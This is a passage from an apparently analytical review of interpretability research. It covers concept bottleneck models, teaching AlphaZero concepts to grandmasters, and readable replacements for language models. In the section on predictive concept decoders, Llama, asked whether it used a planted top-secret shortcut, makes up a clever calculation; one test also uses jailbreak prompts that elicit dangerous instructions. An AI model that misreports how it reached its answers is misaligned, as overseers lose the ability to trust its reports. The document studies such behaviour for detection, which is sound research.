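The paper's comparison of agreement with accuracy in blackjack also contains an error. The results section gives the models' task accuracies as 99.8 and 96.4 per cent, but these are their concept accuracies. According to the paper's description of the models, they predicted the best move correctly 98.9 and 81.3 per cent of the time. The error matters most for the inaccurate model, with which players agreed 74.6 per cent of the time. A task accuracy of 96.4 per cent would suggest that players ignored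 a lot of good advice, but their agreement was much closer to the model's actual accuracy of 81.3 per cent.

A final questionnaire asked participants to judge the explanations, for instance on whether the explanations had helped them understand causes. In the blackjack study, players who saw the accurate model's concepts gave the highest average score, 0.78 out of 1, but players who used the same model without any explanations gave 0.74. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, people's ratings of an explanation were a poor measure of how much it had helped them.

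### Correcting concepts by hand and by simulation

One of the main selling points of concept bottleneck models is that people can correct them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* simulated these corrections with a program that replaced wrong concept predictions with the true values, and the model's accuracy rose. When people made the changes in Furby and colleagues' studies, the concept values usually became more accurate, but the model's predictions mostly did not. The model's accuracy tended to stay the same or fall in dermatology and with the accurate blackjack model. With the inaccurate blackjack model, it rose or stayed the same.

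Most changes did not alter the prediction. Of the 93 changes clinicians made, 14 altered the diagnosis, and of the 243 blackjack players made, 29 altered the suggested move. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models weighted different concepts from the ones people would use. Leakage could also prevent a change from altering the prediction, as in the red-beak example.

People also used the sliders for purposes other than correcting mistakes. The researchers counted a change as a correction if someone moved a slider once and set it close to 0 or 1. By this definition, only 83 of the 243 changes in blackjack were corrections. Many of the others were probably experiments to see how the model would respond. This is a sensible way to learn about the model, but it can leave the concept values less accurate than before. When people changed any concepts, they changed only two or three on average,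 whereas a simulation can correct all of them.

Suppose supplying the true concept values would fix half of a model's wrong predictions. If people notice the faulty concepts in half of those cases and correct them in four fifths of the cases they notice, they will fix only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20 per cent of the wrong predictions. They may also spoil some right predictions by changing concepts that were already correct. The simulated figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what people will achieve.

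The inaccurate blackjack model was well suited to human correction because players could see the cards it had misread. Furby and colleagues also describe an earlier system for recommending documents, in which users edited the concepts in their profiles and recommendations became 20 to 47 per cent more accurate. People presumably know their own interests better than a model can infer them. In another earlier study, people who chose which parts of an image a classifier should use labelled images no better than people who saw fixed predictions (72.7 per cent against 73.6). Correction seems to work when people have reliable information that the model lacks and the model uses it in the way they expect.

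*Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues) automates the correction with a method called CBM-HNMU, which is meant to improve "mutual understanding" between people and networks. The method fits a concept-based student to a network's outputs for classes that the network often confuses. It removes the concepts that contribute most to the student's errors, then trains the original network on the corrected student's outputs. This raised accuracy by about one percentage point on average across six networks.

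The study with people was much narrower than the paper's title suggests. Thirty paid volunteers without special expertise looked at images from the confused classes, each with a concept that the method had removed. They rated whether the concept was a cue for the right class, for the wrong class, or for both. The average ratings were all above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Xiong and colleagues take as evidence that the same cues mislead people and the network. The volunteers did not have to predict what the network would do before or after the correction, or explain why it had changed.

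The volunteers also didn't rate the concepts that the method kept, so it isn't clear that the removed ones were especially misleading. Removing concepts at random raised the network's accuracy too in all six of the paper's comparisons, though by less. In one comparison, on birds, random removal produced three quarters of the method's gain. At least some of the improvement therefore depended little on which concepts the method chose, and a person who took the list of removed concepts as the full explanation would be mistaken.

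Some properties of these models can be tested without people. De Santis and colleagues swapped LCBM's concept values at random and measured how far its accuracy fell, which shows whether its predictions depend on the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) offers synthetic benchmarks for concept bottleneck models used to support or automate human decisions. Because the researchers generate the data and set the labelling rules, they know which concepts should determine each answer. The benchmarks cover leakage, misspecified concepts and the effort interventions require.

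Such tests can identify models whose predictions would not improve even if every correction were right, and there is little point in recruiting clinicians to use those models. The tests can't measure how often people notice a wrong concept, set it correctly and leave the right ones alone.

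## Can people learn concepts that a network has and they lack?

Most of the concept-based students above rely on properties that people have already named, such as "red beak" or "plaque". The work on concept frustration suggests that a student limited to these may be unable to match a network that uses an unnamed one. A student that does match it may be relying on leakage or on unnamed variables. In both cases, people would have to learn a new concept to understand what the network does.

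Chess is a good subject for testing whether people can learn new concepts from a network, because centuries of writing record what people know about the game and programs now play it far better than anyone. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's internal representations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not share and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

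### Finding concepts without names

Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's latent space. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one would score about 61 per cent against the other. The right move in such a position may depend on something the network learned late in training.

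For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred sequence of moves and several worse ones. The researchers looked for a vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred sequence, and zₜ⁻ the list after t moves of a worse one. The product v·z measures how strongly the concept is present. The solution therefore picks out something that is more present throughout the plan AlphaZero chose than in a plan it rejected. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in v, pushes most of them to zero. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities as written, so the method presumably also requires some margin.)

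This produces many vectors, some of which represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. To remove these, Schut and colleagues first checked whether another network could learn each concept. For each vector, they collected other positions in which it satisfied the inequalities, and called these the concept's prototypes. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than a fifth of the prototypes. They distilled the final version into the student using some of the prototypes, then tested it on the rest.

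The student improved more after training on prototypes than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But it also improved more when tested on random positions, so the prototypes taught it something broader than the one concept. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

The researchers then filtered the concepts for novelty. They ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions along which each set of activations varied. They kept a concept only if its vector could be reconstructed more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the grandmasters', however many directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

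A concept can pass the novelty filter even if people already know it. To pass, it only has to be better represented in AlphaZero's games than in the human games the researchers sampled, and a grandmaster might know an idea but rarely get the chance to play it. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is partly subjective, since a new idea in chess usually combines old ones.

### Teaching the grandmasters

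All four participants had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, which differed from player to player. In the first phase, they tried to find the best move in four positions per concept. In the second, they saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they tried new positions from the same concepts. The researchers assigned positions to the first and third phases at random and never told the players which concept a position belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

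| Grandmaster | Before instruction | After instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The last score may be a misprint for 7 of 16, since an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives it as 44 per cent. After instruction, the players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

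One player went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on a concept that Schut and colleagues describe in detail. In one position for this concept, he moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, though the detour seems to waste time. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. If the pawn had not advanced, White would be lost. In another position for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king, an idea the player called "not natural".

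### How much did they learn?

Schut and colleagues report that the players solved 0.85 more positions per concept on average, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. The thirteen changes in score are whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight rises and two falls, so the standard error must be at least 0.3. The gain might still be statistically significant, but much less clearly. A sign test, which uses only whether each score rose or fell, gives a p-value of 0.11. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say a larger one is needed.

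The study also had no human control group, although it compared the network students with others trained on random positions. Schut and colleagues mention that the lesson may have primed the grandmasters to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. They think top players are less susceptible to this because they look for such moves anyway. They may be right, but a player who had just seen AlphaZero's move differ from the natural one in a dozen positions would have good reason to distrust the natural move in the next dozen. Comparing these players with others who studied equally surprising positions from unrelated concepts would distinguish learning the concepts from this general priming.

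Solving similar positions also doesn't show that the players could state the concept. The researchers had no description of it to give them. Schut and colleagues wrote their own descriptions afterwards, such as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that these oversimplify. They concede that it may not be clear what the two positions above have in common for AlphaZero. They linked the vector to known concepts such as control of space, which suggests what it is related to but doesn't define it.

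The third phase tested forward simulation, and the players predicted AlphaZero's move a little under half the time. This is modest evidence that experts can learn some of a network's concepts from well-chosen examples, and weaker evidence that they understood how the network represents them.

### The ultra-strong criterion

Donald Michie, an early British researcher in artificial intelligence, proposed a stricter standard in 1988. As *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) summarises it, a weak learner improves its predictions with more data, and a strong learner also states its hypotheses in symbolic form. An ultra-strong learner also teaches its hypothesis to people, who then perform better than people who studied the training data alone.

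A small decision tree such as Craven and Shavlik's meets the strong criterion, because anyone can print it out. Matching the teacher's accuracy does not show that the tree meets the ultra-strong criterion. The AlphaZero experiment does not show that this criterion was met either, because its players studied solved examples, roughly as Michie's comparison group would, and nobody gave them a hypothesis.

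Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues turned the criterion into an experiment in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). They define a program's comprehensibility to a given population as how accurately, on average, its members can use the program to classify new cases after studying it briefly and putting it away. Most readers of a soft decision tree would fail a similar test from memory.

Their programs came from inductive logic programming, which uses background facts to search for logical rules that account for a set of examples. For instance, from facts about who is whose parent, it could learn that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of someone who is a parent of Y. Participants could not learn the relation in the experiment from examples, but they could apply the definition that a system called Metagol had learned. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls this the first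 experimental demonstration of ultra-strong learning. The result also supports the earlier point that a rule can be hard to find but easy to use.

Some of these systems invent intermediate relations to keep a program short. A program for "great-grandparent" might define a helper relation called p1, and the reader has to work out that it means "grandparent". In the paper's other experiment, Muggleton and colleagues found that how well people understood a program depended on whether it contained such anonymous symbols, as well as on its complexity. An invented concept can therefore shorten a model but make it harder to understand until someone gives the concept a good name.

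### When explanations make people worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measured the effect of an explanation as a difference:

effect = accuracy after examples and explanation − accuracy after examples alone

This measure resembles the simulatability gain, but it counts correct answers to the task instead of correct predictions of a model. If the learned rules are right, the two measures are equivalent. A negative effect means people would have learned more without the machine's help.

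Participants played a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players took turns claiming cells on a map of islands, and won by holding three cells on one island or three with the same resource. The disguise kept people from using what they knew about the original game. Another logic-based system had learned a winning strategy, and participants saw its rules as text and pictures alongside examples. They then chose between two possible moves in new positions.

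The strategy relies on counting pairs, which are lines with two of a player's marks and an empty third cell. A player wins in one move by completing a line. To win in two moves, the player first makes a move that leaves them with exactly two pairs and the opponent with none, since the opponent can block only one. To win in three, the player makes one pair, lets the opponent block it, and then makes the two-pair move. Counting pairs saves the player from having to imagine every reply and every answer to it.

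Short explanations that were easy to carry out led to significantly better play than learning without help, while other explanations from the same kind of system led to significantly worse play. Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window", which limits both how complex the rules can be to describe and how much a person has to keep in mind while applying them. Rules made play worse when they left too many possibilities to search and provided no shortcut.

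This matters for interpretable students because the harmful rules were also symbolic, and anyone could have called them interpretable based on their form. Ai and colleagues cite an older example from chess, in which experts struggled to understand decision trees that a program had learned for endgames because the trees were so complex. Their own trials show that a readable explanation can do harm, but because both the game and the rules were simple, they don't show how often this happens with larger models.

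*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) later extended these trials to lessons taught in sequence, using sorting as the task. Putting the rules into fluent prose may not be enough to teach them. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that explanations written by language models are not yet good enough to teach people an active learning strategy, which is a way of choosing what information to ask for next.

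### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people cannot understand AI with their existing vocabulary and need new words for machine concepts. The AlphaZero study, which Kim also worked on, gives one reason for this view. Describing a concept in ordinary language will make it sound like something people already know, because the words keep their old meanings. For example, "Improve your pieces before attacking" is true of AlphaZero's plan but also of many ordinary ones.

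A new word is useful only if people agree on what it covers. Barbiero and colleagues define a concept as a match between a set of statements and the set of objects that satisfy them. People can convey "red" by using the word or by pointing to red things, but both work only if everyone applies them to the same new objects. The grandmasters had examples but no word, and some of them could still solve new positions, so people can apparently start to use a concept before it has a name. They would probably need a name to discuss it, teach it to others or notice that they disagree about it.

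### Explanatory optimism

New words help only if people can understand the concepts they name. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a concept "alien" if it affects a network's behaviour and people can't understand it however well someone explains it. Their principle of explanatory optimism is that such concepts matter little or not at all. The strong version is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of explanatory complexity, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. In both versions, people may take as much time as they need and use concise explanations and memory aids.

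The idea comes from an analogy with general-purpose computers, any of which can run any other's programs given enough time and memory. Perhaps minds above some threshold can likewise understand each other's explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture this but give no arguments for it. They do argue that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, can succeed only if something like the weak version holds.

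The analogy is of limited help because being able to run a program does not guarantee being able to understand it. The principle also leaves its complexity class undefined, so it is hard to say what would count against it. Barbiero and colleagues, who are also optimistic in principle, add that not every user will find every function easy to understand. A doctor with ten minutes cannot learn a concept that takes years, even if people can learn it in principle.

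Explanatory optimists can accept Hewitt and colleagues' claim that people need new words, as long as people can learn them. The claim conflicts more directly with the practice of restricting a student to a fixed list of familiar concepts. Optimists reject the belief that some concepts will remain impossible for people to learn.

An experiment could test whether new words are needed by giving two groups of experts the same examples and study time. One group would also get a new term with a definition, and the other a description in existing words. If the group with the new term recognised the concept in new cases more often, and agreed with each other more, that would support Hewitt and colleagues' view that new words are needed. If the description worked just as well, a new word would be convenient but not necessary.

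Optimism would gain support if people could learn most of a representative sample of the concepts that affect a network's outputs, and could then predict those outputs. The 13 chess concepts are not a representative sample, because the researchers selected them partly for being teachable to another network. Evidence for alien concepts would have to come from repeated failure. For example, strong players might still be unable to use a concept after months of varied instruction, even though removing it made a network play much worse and other networks learned it from a few dozen examples. An optimist could always reply that nobody had yet found the right explanation, but that reply would become less convincing with each method that failed. The five chess concepts on which the grandmasters did not improve are much weaker evidence, because each player saw only four solved positions per concept.

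## Do people understand the interpretable replacements built for language models?

Researchers have built readable replacements for whole language models or parts of them, and these are far larger than the trees and concept lists above. The evidence that people can understand these replacements is mainly their size, automatic scores and case studies by the researchers who built them.

### Replacing neurons with sparse features

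Besides attention heads, a transformer has blocks of ordinary neurons, which process each position in a text separately. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude language models, replaced the neurons with a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025).

They call the replacement a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder receives a block's input and reproduces the block's output:

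aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ·xₖ),  ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗ·aₖ, summed over every layer k up to l

Here xₖ is the list of activations that enters layer k, aₖ is the list of feature strengths at that layer, and ŷₗ is the estimate of block l's output. E and D are learned, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error at every block plus a penalty on active features. This is stricter than ordinary distillation because the transcoder has to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its final answer.

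The largest transcoder for an 18-layer language model had 10 million features. When it replaced all the neurons but left the original attention heads in place, the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) matched the original model's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The researchers tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Errors can accumulate because each layer receives slightly wrong activations from the layers before it.

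To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add a correction for the transcoder's error at each layer and hold the attention patterns at their original values. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but the corrections supply everything the features missed, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the output. One of Moreira and colleagues' student models achieved high fidelity in a similar way, by receiving the teacher's score as an input.

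Ameisen and colleagues warn that even the corrected replacement may use different mechanisms from the original model. They therefore shifted the original model's activations along a feature's direction and checked whether later features and the output changed as the replacement predicted. The changes were generally of the expected kind, with some deviations.

People read the result as a graph that connects words in the prompt to features and features to the output. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote each word's first letter. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it affects the output by directing attention, which their method doesn't explain.

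A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. The researchers say this is too much to interpret at once, so they built an interactive viewer and drew simplified diagrams that group similar features under one label. A person who understands the acronym diagram therefore understands a hand-made summary of a pruned graph for one prompt.

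### Language models with few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make the language model itself readable. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in their sparsest models. The models learn from Python code, not from a teacher. The researchers compare them with ordinary "dense" models that predict code about equally well, but nothing makes the two kinds of model work the same way internally.

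The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit, the fewest units that could still do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. At equal overall performance, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in the dense one. Disabling just the circuit for a task badly damaged performance on that task.

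Gao and colleagues describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability, so they also worked through three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark and another records which kind it is. An attention head then uses the first unit to find the mark and the second to copy its kind to the end of the text.

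Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a list within a list. From this mechanism, the researchers predicted two kinds of failure. A very long list would dilute the average, so the model would close too few brackets. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment would raise the average, so the model would close too many. Both predictions were correct, and the failure on long lists also occurred in dense models of similar ability.

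These predictions are better evidence of understanding than the size of the circuit, because the researchers used their account of the model to predict mistakes it would make on unusual inputs. Friedman and colleagues' simplified proxies could mislead people about such inputs. But the people who made the predictions had built the model and spent a day on the circuit, and two successes are too few to show how often such predictions would be right.

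The explanations also cover only part of what each component does. The quotation-mark circuit uses nine of the 41 connections its main components have to the rest of the network. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and components that the researchers left out of their account have 1,217 more. Gao and colleagues think the bracket circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task to guide the search.

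A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also counts zeros as trivially interpretable. By that count, a model with one nonzero weight in a thousand would be 99.9 per cent interpretable even if none of its nonzero weights could be explained, so the fraction of nonzero weights explained is more informative.

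Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce a competitive language model.

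### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Because of this drawback, Gao and colleagues also tried using sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before each attention or neuron block. Training penalises translation errors in both directions. It also penalises any difference between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that begin in one model and finish in the other. This makes the sparse model a student of the dense model's internal steps.

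The researchers then chose a unit in the sparse model that appeared to represent whether a quotation mark was single or double. They gave the models text that opened with a double mark, changed the unit's activation to its value for a single mark, and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

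These results show that a change people can describe in the sparse model has roughly the expected effect in the dense one. They cover two hand-picked units in small models, and Gao and colleagues call them preliminary. A unit could also pass this test if its bridge pointed to a direction that can influence the dense model's answer but that the model doesn't normally use to produce it.

### Concepts that answer questions about a model

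In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), Huang, Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce built a system that answers questions in ordinary language about another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An encoder reads the model's activations and, for each token, keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts. A decoder, an adapted copy of the same model, receives only those concepts and a question, such as whether the model assumes that the user is a woman.

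The researchers first trained the encoder and decoder together on web text. The encoder read activations from one stretch of a passage, and the decoder predicted the words that came next in the passage. Training the decoder to match Llama's predictions instead gave slightly worse results. The researchers then trained the decoder on questions about what Llama assumes about its users, with answers based on how Llama had behaved.

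The system answered questions about users' gender and age, which this second stage had left out, about as accurately as a decoder that could read all the activations. Limiting it to 16 concepts lowered its performance more on some other tasks. In one, the researchers used prompts that trick Llama into giving dangerous instructions, and asked the decoder what Llama was thinking about. With the most complicated kind of trick, the decoder recognised the harmful request more than three times as often without the limit.

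A correct answer doesn't necessarily reveal how Llama reached its output. In another test, the prompt contained the answer to a hard question about prime numbers, described as a top-secret shortcut. When the researchers asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to make up a clever calculation, whereas the decoder often mentioned the top-secret shortcut. But the decoder could have recovered the prompt from the activations without detecting that Llama had used the shortcut. Testing the decoder on prompts where Llama ignored the shortcut would distinguish between these explanations.

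People can inspect the concepts behind an answer, but at 16 concepts per token, a 16-token message produces up to 256 entries, far more than the maximum of 32 concepts that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommended. After training, another language model describes each concept based on its strongest examples. When the decoder had to identify whether Llama represented a user as male, two of the relevant concepts had descriptions about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A reader might guess the connection to gender, but the descriptions don't mention it. The decoder also receives each concept's exact strength, which could carry information that the description leaves out, as in leakage.

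Huang and colleagues also used the concepts to check surprising answers. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder cited legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts included legal contexts. The same description also included full stops and references to future events, so this concept might be active in many other texts. The count would be more informative if it were compared with a count for harmless requests.

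The evidence is better for a mistake in arithmetic. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder's output mentioned times and dates in about 30 per cent of such cases. Date concepts were among the most active over 90 per cent of the time. Earlier research found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, which is direct evidence that those neurons help cause it.

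Huang and colleagues measured how interpretable the concepts were by giving each description to a language model and scoring how well it could predict when the concept would be active. The model stands in for a human reader, just as language models stood in for participants in simulation tests. The average score rose with more training data and then levelled off. Huang and colleagues suggest that training with a human decoder would make the concepts readable to people, and they call their own decoder a "(very rough)" proxy for a person.

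### Automatic scores for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether automatic scores of this kind depend on a network having learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activate the feature.

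In the largest model, the trained network and the random copies had similar scores. A control that gave each word a new random representation every time it occurred scored close to chance.

The likely reason is that a random network still responds in a consistent way to each word. A sparse autoencoder can find a feature that is active only for "Tuesday", and a language model can describe it perfectly. To test for this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens:

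H = −Σ p(t) · log p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature for a single token has H = 0. In trained networks, H rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features there were more abstract. In the random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. The trained networks did have different features, but the automatic score missed the difference.

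However, Heap and colleagues cite earlier research in which automatic scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and the gap was also wider for their own smallest models. Another earlier study found that sparse autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language, where many useful concepts correspond to rare words. The problem may therefore be limited to certain model sizes and kinds of data, though people most need automatic scores for larger language models.

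Heap and colleagues recommend reporting scores for a randomised network as a baseline, which would serve the same purpose as measuring how well people predict a model's outputs before they see an explanation. They do not claim that sparse autoencoders fail to find learned features. They tested sparse autoencoders, not transcoders or Huang and colleagues' encoder, but nothing about those methods obviously prevents the same problem.

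### When a replacement contains nothing suspicious

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that finding no features or circuits related to deception in a replacement would not show that the original language model is safe. Two networks can produce the same output by different methods, so the replacement may contain mechanisms that the original lacks, or lack ones that it has. The review calls this the proxy fidelity problem.

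The methods above could miss some of a model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs leave out how the model directs its attention, and their corrections contain whatever the features did not reproduce. Deception that depended on either would not appear as a readable feature.

When researchers find a suspicious feature in the replacement, they can check it by changing the corresponding activations in the original model and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Finding no such feature is harder to check, because they don't know which activations to change.

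Barez and colleagues propose testing replacements with interchange interventions. In the quotation-mark example, researchers would run both the replacement and the original model on two texts, one with single marks and one with double. In each model, they would copy the value that represents the kind of mark from one run into the other. If the replacement's account is right, both models should switch to the other mark. Researchers can also use such swaps in training, by penalising a replacement whenever its response differs from the original's.

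The review's other suggestion is to prove a mathematical limit on how much two models' internal computations can differ, given how accurately one reconstructs the other. This would be useful because interchange tests cover only the variables and inputs that someone thought to try.

Gao and colleagues' circuits do not fully pass a related test called causal scrubbing. This test requires that any two activations with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable, and that replacing supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other texts not hurt performance. The researchers used an easier test, which fixes the supposedly irrelevant activations at their averages.

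### Rebuilding a model from its description

Some AI safety researchers have proposed a test that relies only on descriptions of a network's components. They would describe what each component does, then train a small model to imitate a person following that description. If a component in an image network supposedly detects edges, people would mark edges in pictures and the small model would learn from their marks. If a later component supposedly finds cars from the positions of wheels and windows, people would receive those positions and say where the car is. The researchers would then connect the small models in the same arrangement as the original components and measure how well the whole system performs.

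This is a stronger test than matching a transcoder to a network. A transcoder learns from the original component's outputs, so it can reproduce details missing from its labels. The rebuilt component learns only from what people do with the description. If the description omits something the network needs, performance should fall unless people supply it from their own knowledge. Unlike an automatic score, the test would also show whether people can use each description.

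People's own knowledge is also the main weakness of the test. Someone who reads "detects dogs" will recognise dogs well, even if the original component responds only to fur. The rebuilt network could then match or exceed the original's accuracy even though the description is false. Researchers could reduce this risk by putting one rebuilt component at a time into the original network and checking whether it reproduces the original's mistakes too.

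How well people understand a replacement also depends on the size of its components. If each component only combines two inputs with an AND, people can describe it exactly and still not know what the network as a whole is doing. Larger components make the network as a whole easier to follow, but people may be unable to describe them accurately or carry out the same computation themselves.

A large model would require an enormous amount of human work. If people made 100 judgements for each feature, at ten seconds each, the 10 million features of Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for the 18-layer model would take about 1,400 years of full-time work, and Huang and colleagues' 32,768 concepts would take between four and five years. A general model trained to imitate how people follow any description would reduce this work, but researchers would then have to show that it imitated people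 accurately on descriptions they had never tried.

Running a separate small model for every component would also take a lot of compute. To avoid this, the proposal is to distil the assembled system into one network. That network would again be opaque and might disagree with the original, as Stanton and colleagues' student models did with their teachers. Engineers could keep the assembled system and run it on any case they wanted to check.

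Researchers could start with a much smaller experiment. They could replace one dog detector in a well-studied image network with a person who sees only the labelled activations from the previous layer, then measure the change in accuracy on about 100 images.
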